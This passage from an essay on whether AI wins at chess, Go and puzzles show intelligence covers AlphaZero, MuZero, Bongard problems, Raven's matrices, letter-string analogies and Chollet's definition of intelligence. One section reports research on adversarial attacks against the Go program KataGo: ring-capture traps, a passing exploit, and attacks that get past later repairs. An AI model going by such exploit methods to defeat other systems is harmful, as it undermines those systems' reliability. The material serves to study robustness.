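The trick with rotated boards doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards. AlphaZero didn't use it, or any settings tuned for Go. It used the same learning method and network design for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The researchers adjusted only a few details for each game, such as how much randomness to add during self-play. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24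 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess training took nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. One chip would have needed about five years to generate them.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the computer champion, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

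AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero was more selective, but these counts don't measure the total computation, because passing a position through a large neural network takes far more arithmetic than adding up Stockfish's features, and the programs ran on different kinds of chip. AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

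Chess programs that combined neural networks with alpha-beta had been weaker than conventional ones. The researchers suggested that this was because a network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and minimax selects extreme scores, so one large error can be passed up the tree and determine the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages many scores, so errors tend to cancel out. But network errors cannot be a general obstacle to using alpha-beta, because Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, kept alpha-beta, and made the program much stronger.

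*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong. The claim is true of the method, though each trained copy played only one game.

### Planning without the rules

When AlphaZero looked ahead, it still used the rules of the game to work out what position each move would lead to. Such exact rules are seldom available outside board games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that looks ahead using a model it learns for itself.

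MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the board, or the picture on a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move and produces the next hidden state, along with any points the move would score. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a predicted result, as AlphaZero's network does. The search works as before, but moves between hidden states instead of real positions. Training compares the network's predictions for five moves ahead with what happened and with what the search recommended. A hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, as long as it leads to good predictions.

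MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its learned model still worked well when the search ran for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The game software supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the result at the end of each game, so MuZero did without the rules only when it looked ahead to future positions.

The same method set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games, although search helped much less there than in Go. It trained on 20 billion frames for each game, or about ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version that reused its old experience more thoroughly trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, but its median score was only about a third as high.

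### What each system was given and what it learned

From Deep Blue to MuZero, the designers supplied less and less knowledge of the game, and the programs learned more through practice. But the finished programs could not do a wider range of things, and even a small change to the rules could cause problems. In Go, the second player receives extra points as compensation for moving second, and AlphaGo's value network had trained only on games where this compensation was 7.5 points. Its makers therefore tested it in handicap games using a non-standard system that kept the 7.5 points.

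The practice figures below are in different units because the papers report different things. For MuZero's board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the number of positions used in training, counting a position again each time the program trains on it.

| System | Given by its makers | Learned | Experience used | Other tasks without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, about 8,000 features, opening library, endgame tables | Almost nothing | Summary of 700,000 grandmaster games | None |
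| AlphaGo (2015) | Rules, some hand-written features, human games | Which moves to consider, how to judge positions | 160,000 human games, over 31 million self-play games | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, grid structure, board symmetries | The same, without human examples | 4.9 million self-play games in the short run, 29 million in the long run | None |
| AlphaZero | Rules, grid structure | The same, separately for each game | 44 million self-play games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | None; one copy per game |
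| MuZero | Legal moves in the actual position, results, grid structure | The same, plus a model of what each move leads to | About 2 billion training positions per board game, 20 billion frames per Atari game | None; one copy per game |

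## The case that game victories show narrow skill

Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and each trained copy of AlphaZero could play only the game it had practised. People who reject the games as tests of intelligence cite this narrowness, but they usually also object that a winning program chooses its moves in a way people don't and that it needed far more practice than anyone gets in a lifetime. Any of these three objections can be true without the others, and they are not equally good evidence that a program lacks intelligence.

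### Counting out and zeroing in

The complaint about method goes back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works through sequences of moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Chess programs worked by counting out, which he argued was a different kind of process from zeroing in.

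Newell, Shaw and Simon, whose work Dreyfus was attacking, estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before making a move. That is too few to find an undefended rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders, and then to examine what follows. Dreyfus doubted that the player counts thousands more possibilities unconsciously. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, he asked, why doesn't it continue until it finds the best move? And if it is inadequate, what does the player gain by doing the same thing consciously and more slowly? He concluded that cues from the whole board, at the edge of the player's awareness, make some areas look promising or dangerous.

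Dreyfus expected programs to do well where counting out moves was enough and to fail where a player needed a sense of the whole board. Results up to 1965 supported him. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. But counting out later proved enough to beat Kasparov. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already pointed to the weak step in the argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

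Dreyfus's description of people has proved more accurate than his prediction about machines. Go programs did need something like zeroing in, and AlphaGo's policy network supplied it by giving every move a probability before the search had counted out anything. Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only about 90 points below the full program that beat Fan Hui. Dreyfus thought digital computers could not zero in, but the network ran on them, although nobody had written its rules by hand.

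### Chess as a sport

John McCarthy complained that chess programmers had stopped trying to learn anything. In *AI as Sport*, a book review published the month after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) returned to the comparison with fruit flies. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. They would have learned some science but would mainly have had "very fast fruit flies". He noted that programs needed many millions of times as much computing as a person does to play at this level, and he took this as a sign of how little researchers understood.

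McCarthy listed human methods that the chess programs of 1997 lacked. People look only at promising moves, as early programs had. One early Soviet program ignored moves that resembled ones it had already found to be bad, unless something important had changed. The programs of 1997 instead rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide the board into regions, analyse each one partly on its own, and then consider how they affect each other. McCarthy suggested that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as on a normal one, while existing programs could not search deeply.

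McCarthy thought that a strong Go program would have to divide the board into parts. AlphaGo won although nobody had programmed it to do this, but its success partly supports him, because its search was far more selective than Deep Blue's. Much of the computing had moved from the match to the training. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines.

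### Three complaints about the machines

Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. After Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match with Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, in the way that something can fly without flapping its wings.

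In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach almost the opposite conclusion. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men agreed about how the machine worked but disagreed about whether "thinking" means getting a certain result or getting it in a certain way.

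McDermott accepted that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, since it could not recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about its games. But he rejected the popular argument that it was unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied, which we would call insight because he is unaware of the comparisons. A computer making the same comparisons would look laborious, but McDermott thought it would deserve the same credit if it got essentially the same results.

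The three complaints fit the game programs to different degrees.

| System | Does only one thing | Chooses moves in an unhuman way | Needed more practice than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | Yes: it relied on searching vast numbers of positions | No |
| AlphaGo | Yes | Partly: it picks out likely moves at once, but then searches far more than people do | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes for each copy, though one method learned three games | Partly, as with AlphaGo | Yes |
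| MuZero | Yes for each copy, though one method learned board and video games | Partly: it searches a model that it learned for itself | Yes |

A person who played ten games of chess a day for 40 years would play 146,000 games. AlphaZero played 44 million in training, about 300 times as many.

Chollet's remark that developers can "buy" skill applies to both ends of this table. Deep Blue's makers used chess knowledge, and AlphaZero's makers used practice games. In both cases they got skill at one game, which is enough to show that the finished player lacked general ability, whatever its method. A need for enormous amounts of practice is separate evidence about how well the system learns. As McDermott's condition implies, a method unlike a human's proves little unless it also leads to different results.

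### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned from about 57 million games in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo rather than against itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the weights.

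The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass, which let the adversary end the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but this was close to a technicality, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass too soon. They then trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of such a game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

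The adversary's results against KataGo, with the rule about passing switched off again, were:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at about 128 simulations a move. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The team also gave KataGo a billion simulations on each of five positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move every time.

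Amateurs easily beat the adversary, although it beats a program that beats professionals. People can also copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a leading KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

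In ordinary play, programs have the advantage over people. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match in 2026, but he received two free stones and extra time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

The Go program KataGo evaluates most groups of stones better than any person, but it gets ring-shaped groups wrong, which seldom come up when it plays itself. This suggests that its skill is narrow even within Go, because amateurs who learn how to tell whether a surrounded group can survive have no trouble applying the idea to a ring.

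Self-play can preserve such a gap. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero-style training with perfect play in small games, including Connect Four. It counts positions that a player should lose but wins because the opponent, a copy of the same program, makes a mistake. The network then learns from the win that the position was good. Something similar may have happened with KataGo. If neither side detects that a ring of stones is in danger, the ring usually survives and the network learns that rings are safe.

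The contest was unequal in one respect, because KataGo could not learn while the adversary played a million games against it. No human champion has faced an opponent like that, and some might have strange weaknesses too. But a person who lost a ring of stones in one game would watch for the same attack in the next.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trap was under way. The original adversary gradually won less often, and eventually lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations a move, still by capturing rings.

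Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after another year of training, along with two others. One was to train KataGo and an adversary in alternation for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new version of the attack each time. The other was to change the type of network. KataGo's network processed the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might have learned a local way of judging groups that failed on large ones. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program using a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained a new attack against each system.

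| Repair | Attack's wins at 65,536 simulations a move |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions containing the trap (KataGo network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The first two repairs worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on and made new attacks harder to find. But changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it was often enough to get past them, even though people find all the versions about equally easy to defend against. More search sometimes helped. One attack on the nine-round system won 81% of games at 512 simulations a move but only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, on the KataGo network of December 2023, used no ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

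*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) got a better result with a network that combined transformer layers with the usual kind. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. More importantly, the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is easier to defend against than a newly trained one.

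KataGo has since adopted transformers too. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is good evidence about ordinary games, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer program was still vulnerable to the ring, although it won two of its three games against professionals.

### People also search and practise

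Defenders of the games reply that human champions search and practise too. Grandmasters start as children, play and study for decades, and learn from centuries of other people's games. They also begin with a brain shaped by evolution and years of experience of the physical world, while AlphaZero begins with random weights. Part of the 300-fold difference in practice therefore comes from what people already know before their first game, rather than from a difference in the ability to learn.

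Critics can accept this reply about practice and still say that what people bring to the game is what matters. A child who has never seen Go already understands what it means to surround something, and uses the same understanding to herd sheep or play football. This is why Chollet counts both built-in knowledge and experience when he compares learners. Critics can still object that the programs do only one thing, whereas Kasparov, who had spent most of his life on chess, could also give a press conference.

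### The AI effect

Another common reply is that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now called the AI effect, in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. *Happy Deep Blue Day* (2006), a blog post marking the anniversary of the chess match, records a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented".

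Even Deep Blue's makers seemed reluctant to call it AI. On its website for the matches, IBM answered no to the question of whether the machine used artificial intelligence. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) objected that its main methods, alpha-beta search and an evaluation function, were among the first that AI researchers developed. He saw the same pattern in other branches of AI, such as computer vision and expert systems. Once a branch succeeded, its researchers set up their own conferences and stopped calling their work AI, leaving AI with its failures and its newest, unproven ideas.

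But Korf's point is about credit, and Deep Blue can be a triumph of AI research without being intelligent. The charge of redefining intelligence is more serious, and some of the timing looks suspicious. One paper at the 1997 workshop on the match was already titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", according to the contents list in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997).

The critics' best answer to the charge that they keep changing the standard for intelligence is that people should change their minds when they learn something. Hofstadter made a definite prediction and gave up the belief behind it when the prediction failed. If he had kept to his old standard, as his opponents wanted, he would have had to call a machine intelligent even though it could only play chess. The demand for breadth also predates computers' victories at chess. Turing's sample questions in 1950 included a sonnet, a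 sum and a chess problem. The charge is fair against anyone who rejects each success without ever saying what would count, but not against Dreyfus, who made claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Methods that spread beyond games

The defenders' strongest evidence is that the methods used to win at chess and Go also work outside games. Researchers have used AlphaZero's method to find faster ways to multiply matrices, and they have also applied self-play to programming. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a language model practises by planting bugs in software and then trying to repair them.

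Critics reply that people still have to turn each new problem into a suitable game, which can be difficult. The software paper analyses how its own game can fail. According to the paper, self-play in chess and Go should reach superhuman strength given enough computing and a large enough network, because each side improves by finding better ways to win under fixed rules. In the software game, the bug-planting side instead earns the most when the repairing side succeeds rarely but not never. A sufficiently clever bug-planter can produce that success rate with problems that teach the other side nothing useful, and progress then stops. To prevent this, the paper suggests tying the problems closely to real material and limiting the amount of self-play, so people still have to decide what is worth practising.

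## Puzzle tests of abstraction before 2019

Long before computers beat the best players at chess or Go, some researchers thought recognizing a new pattern was a better sign of intelligence than expert play. Chess players can prepare for years, which is impossible with a pattern they have never seen. Before Chollet published ARC in 2019, researchers had tested machines on Bongard problems, Raven's matrices and letter-string analogies.

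### Bongard problems

Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, published 100 visual puzzles in a 1967 book on pattern recognition. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left that share a property and six on the right that lack it, and the solver has to state the rule that separates the two groups. In problem 9, the shapes on the left have smooth outlines and those on the right don't. In problem 19, the shapes have a narrow neck, horizontal on the left and vertical on the right. Most people have never thought about the necks of abstract shapes, so they have to come up with the idea while looking at the pictures.

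According to *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018), Bongard designed the puzzles to illustrate the challenges an intelligent vision system must overcome. Hofstadter made them famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also contained his failed prediction about chess programs. He thought skill at Bongard problems came close to the core of intelligence, because a solver has to try a description of the pictures, notice that it fails and look for another, deciding each time which details to ignore. Deep Blue's designers could list about 8,000 features of a chess position in advance, but it is much harder to list the features that might matter in the next Bongard problem.

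For decades machines did badly on Bongard's 100 problems. One program could reliably solve only about 10 of them. The first good results came from vision-language models, language models that also accept pictures. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models on problems 2 to 100. They compared the results with those Wüst and colleagues had reported for people and for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

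| Solver | Solved, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| Five best people, on average | 63 |
| Average person | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with added programs | 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 |
| o1 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 24 |

In the version with added programs, the model first proposes 12 rules. To check a rule, the model writes short programs that sort the pictures, leaving some numbers for a separate search to fill in. For problem 11, which contrasts elongated shapes with compact ones, a program can measure how circular each shape is, and the search finds the best cut-off. If no program sorts at least 90% of the example pictures correctly, the model judges the pictures in words instead.

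Some of the failures involved combining ideas. In problem 75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The models did about as well as people, or better, on earlier problems about triangles and about concavity, but they didn't suggest the combined rule.

The models may also have remembered some answers, since the problems have been on a public website for years. To check, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the left and right sides, and Claude's accuracy hardly changed (83.5% before, 83.8% after). But Claude was given the rule in this check and only had to sort pictures by it, so the result is weak evidence about whether it had read the solutions.

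To avoid old answers, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated 108,797 new problems in Bongard's format for *RuleForge*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol to pick the rule from a list and to state it in its own words. On problems that combined two rules, it picked correctly 84.1% of the time but stated the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time. A small language model graded the stated rules and agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample. Bongard's original format is therefore much harder, because it offers no list to choose from. When GPT-6-Sol was given a rule in words, it could usually write a program that drew correct examples, so its main difficulty was finding the rule.

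### Raven's matrices

A typical Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from eight choices. Suppose the first row shows one, two and three circles, the second shows one, two and three triangles, and the third shows one square, two squares and a gap. The answer is three squares. Harder items combine several rules, such as changing the shading along the rows and the size down the columns.

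The British psychologist John Raven devised his Progressive Matrices in the 1930s for a study of how heredity and upbringing affect intellectual disability. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, explain that he had to test whole families in homes, schools and noisy workplaces, and that some of the people couldn't read. He therefore needed a test that was short, wordless and easy to explain. The test predicts scores on other intelligence tests unusually well. When researchers map tests so that those with closely related scores lie near each other, Raven's matrices are near the centre. Many psychologists regard them as the best intelligence test that uses a single type of question.

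That evidence comes from people, however, and a machine built for the matrices need not follow the same pattern.

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called ANALOGY to answer a related type of question, "Figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" If A is a dot inside a square, B is the same dot outside the square, and C is a dot inside a triangle, the answer is a dot outside a triangle. The program described the change from A to B and the change from C to each candidate, then chose the candidate whose change matched best. It could solve many questions from tests for college entrants.

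Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell studied how students solved Raven's harder matrices and in 1990 built two programs to imitate them. One performed about as well as a typical student in their sample, and the other about as well as the best. The better program could keep track of more goals at once, and the researchers thought this ability explained much of the difference between good and average solvers. They also found that about five kinds of rule, such as a steady increase along a row, accounted for most of the items.

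In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues point out that such programs usually worked from symbolic descriptions of the pictures and followed strategies written by people. The programs helped to explain how people solve the puzzles, but much of the intelligence in their answers came from their designers.

### PGM and the limits of practice

Neural networks can learn from the pictures themselves, but they need far more examples than Raven drew. Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind therefore built a program that generates puzzles from the rules Carpenter, Just and Shell had listed. Their collection, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), has 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. In one puzzle, the third picture in each row has a shape in a given place only if both of the other pictures have one there. The kinds of shape, their colours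 and the lines behind them vary at random to distract the solver.

Standard image-recognition networks did poorly. The best scored 42.0%, compared with 62.6% for a network designed to compare pictures in pairs and 12.5% for guessing. The researchers also trained a network on the eight choices without the grid, and it still scored 22.4%. This is a small sign of a shortcut, a way of getting right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure.

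Two years later, in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2020) raised the score to 98.0% with an improved network that went through the training puzzles about 240 times. This solved PGM by the usual standard, but Barrett and colleagues had also made versions in which the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in a controlled way. In one, the training puzzles use the lower half of the range of sizes and colours, and the test puzzles use the upper half.

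| Test puzzles | Barrett and colleagues' network | Jahrens and Martinetz's network |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as in training | 62.6% | 98.0% |
| Values between those in training | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| Values beyond those in training | 17.2% | 14.9% |

The better network did slightly worse than the old one when the test differed from what it had practised, although Jahrens and Martinetz had not tuned it for these versions. When Barrett and colleagues left every rule about the colour of shapes out of training, their network scored 12.5% on puzzles with such rules, the same as random guessing. It had practised rules about the colour of lines, such as lines getting darker, but did not apply them to shapes, which a person who understood the rules would almost certainly do.

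People vary in how well they solve these puzzles. In informal trials by Barrett and colleagues, participants with a lot of experience of such tests could score over 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions.

### RAVEN and the answer-choice shortcut

The shortcut was far worse in RAVEN, a machine-made puzzle set from 2019 with more varied layouts. Its generator made each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the right answer. Suppose the answer is a large black square, and three wrong choices are a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. Most of these four are large, most are black and most are square, so anyone can pick the large black square without looking at the grid.

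Two teams, led by Hu and by Benny, independently discovered that networks could often solve RAVEN puzzles by looking only at the answer choices. Yang and Kunda write that these networks scored from over 70% to over 90%, and that some beat networks that saw the whole puzzle. A high score on RAVEN was therefore no evidence that a network could find the rules.

Hu's team repaired the set by picking three attributes and two values for each, then offering all eight combinations as choices. Each value appears in exactly four choices, so there is no majority to follow. Benny's team instead made each new choice by altering a randomly picked earlier one. With either repair, the accuracy of networks given only the choices fell below 20%.

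Other picture sets besides RAVEN were also flawed. In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) reviewed the sets then used to test whether networks grasp relations such as "same" and "different", and found shortcomings in all of them. Networks were already better than people at naming objects in photographs, but still struggled with such relations, some of which even bees can learn.

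General-purpose models can attempt the matrices without special training. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten of them puzzles from RAVEN and a new set with strings of characters in place of pictures. The models did better on the strings, and the best models matched or beat people on them. Nine volunteers averaged only about 44% on the strings, while people in an earlier study averaged 81% on RAVEN's pictures. The two sets contain different puzzles, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models had more trouble reading the pictures than reasoning about them.

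### Letter strings and Copycat

If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people say ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Replacing the last letter with d fits the example just as well, but most people find the result, ijd, a poor answer.

Hofstadter devised these puzzles in the 1980s as a small world for studying analogy. They require almost no knowledge, but they often force the solver to see the same letters in a new way. For iijjkk, the natural answer is iijjll, which treats each pair as a unit. In xyz, the last letter has no successor. One good answer is wyz, which treats xyz as a mirror image of abc and moves the first letter back instead of the last letter forward.

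Copycat, a program that Hofstadter developed with his student Melanie Mitchell, solves these puzzles by running many small routines in a partly random order. Some propose links between letters, some group letters together, and others break up groups that don't fit. A network of concepts such as "successor" and "opposite" influences which routines run next, and concepts that prove useful become more active. The program acts more randomly when its links and groups fit together poorly, and less randomly as the fit improves. On xyz it usually answered xyd, but it sometimes found wyz and rated that answer more highly.

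Copycat is unusual among the programs described so far because its makers cared more about how it reached an answer than about its score. Its concepts were all hand-written and covered only letter strings, so it was as narrow as a chess program.

### The dispute over language models

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave new letter-string problems to 57 undergraduates and to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem without having been trained for the task. The researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

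Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West gave it problems with an invented alphabet and with larger steps between letters. GPT-3 mostly failed, while people still did well.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, the co-creator of Copycat, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more broadly, using rearranged alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that the models were about 60% accurate with the ordinary alphabet, somewhat below the adults, and that they had great difficulty with symbols, while people did not. Lewis and Mitchell also tested matrices made of digits. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), moving the blank from the last cell to another hurt the models' performance but made little difference to people's.

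Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2025 that the altered problems also test counting. To find the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, a model has to locate a letter in a list and move along it, which it might fail to do even if it understood the analogy. When they let a model run code for such steps, it did better. This is a fair defence of the model's grasp of the rule, but people managed the whole task without a computer, and Lewis and Mitchell had claimed that the models' ability was less robust than people's.

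Newer models have produced different results. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five of them on 1,200 problems with a scrambled alphabet. For example, if part of the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z, and mqa becomes mqt, then qat becomes qaz. Half the problems used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
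|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2025 study averaged 51.5% on the harder problems, and four of the five models scored higher. An unfamiliar alphabet is no longer an obstacle for the best models. The critics may still have been right about GPT-3, which failed the test that GPT-5.4 passes. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and several models still had specific weaknesses. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, solved only 3% of the harder problems that required repairing a faulty sequence.

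### Training for the test

When they introduced PGM, Barrett and colleagues warned that preparation can spoil an intelligence test even for people, who may learn tricks that work only on that test. A million practice puzzles is far more preparation than any person gets. But because the puzzles are generated, the test's makers know the rule behind each one and can keep some rules out of training. If they had not done so, the 98.0% score on PGM would have looked like mastery of abstract reasoning.

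The same thing happens with Bongard-style problems. Xu and colleagues trained small models on 86,000 of the problems they had generated, then tested them on new problems with familiar rules and on new combinations of rules. The scores below are for picking the rule from a list.

| Model | Familiar rules | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 87.3% | 58.7% |
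| UniLIP-3B before training | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| UniLIP-3B after training | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6-Sol, with no special training | 68.8% | 84.1% |

After training, both small models, Qwen3-VL-4B and UniLIP-3B, scored higher on familiar rules than GPT-6-Sol, a far more capable system. GPT-6-Sol stayed well ahead on new combinations, where Qwen3-VL-4B got slightly worse with training. UniLIP-3B improved on both, so practice can teach something that carries over, but the score on familiar rules does not reveal which model has learned it.

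Small hand-made sets are harder to practise on, but their answers can leak into a model's training data. Bongard's 100 problems have been public since 1967, so data collected from much of the internet may include them and their answers. In ARC, Chollet took precautions against both practice and leaked answers.

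## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the test he built on it

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. His 2019 paper expresses this as a formula, but nobody can compute it, so he built ARC to measure the same quantity indirectly.

### Intelligence as skills and as the ability to learn

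Chollet sorts earlier ideas about intelligence into two traditions. One treats intelligence as a collection of skills. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Researchers in this tradition tried to encode human skills as rules and store human knowledge in databases, and many AI textbooks before the mid-1980s did not mention learning.

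The other tradition treats intelligence as the ability to learn. Turing supposed in 1950 that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". A similar view underlies a definition of AI that goes back to McCarthy: making machines do tasks that they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

Chollet thinks both traditions are wrong about the human mind. People learn things that evolution could not have provided for, such as linear algebra, but they start life with assumptions that make some things much easier to learn than others. He thinks a test of intelligence should measure the ability to learn. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new. ARC is meant to test only fluid intelligence.

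### Levels of generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes four levels.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only what its makers worked out completely | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
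| Broad | Surprises across a wide family of related tasks | Walking into a strange kitchen and making coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many fields | People |

A situation can be new to a program even though its programmer foresaw it and wrote code to handle it. Chollet therefore wants to test "developer-aware" generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before.

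Chollet uses a simple imaginary program to show why a skill score cannot measure the level of generalisation. The program stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action. With enough stored situations it could reach any level of skill, but more data would not improve its ability to generalise. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

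To interpret a score, we need to know what the system started with, how much it practised, and how far the test differed from the practice.

### The formula

Chollet's formula brings these together. The intelligence of a system is

*I* = average over tasks in the scope of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ Pr(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The terms are:

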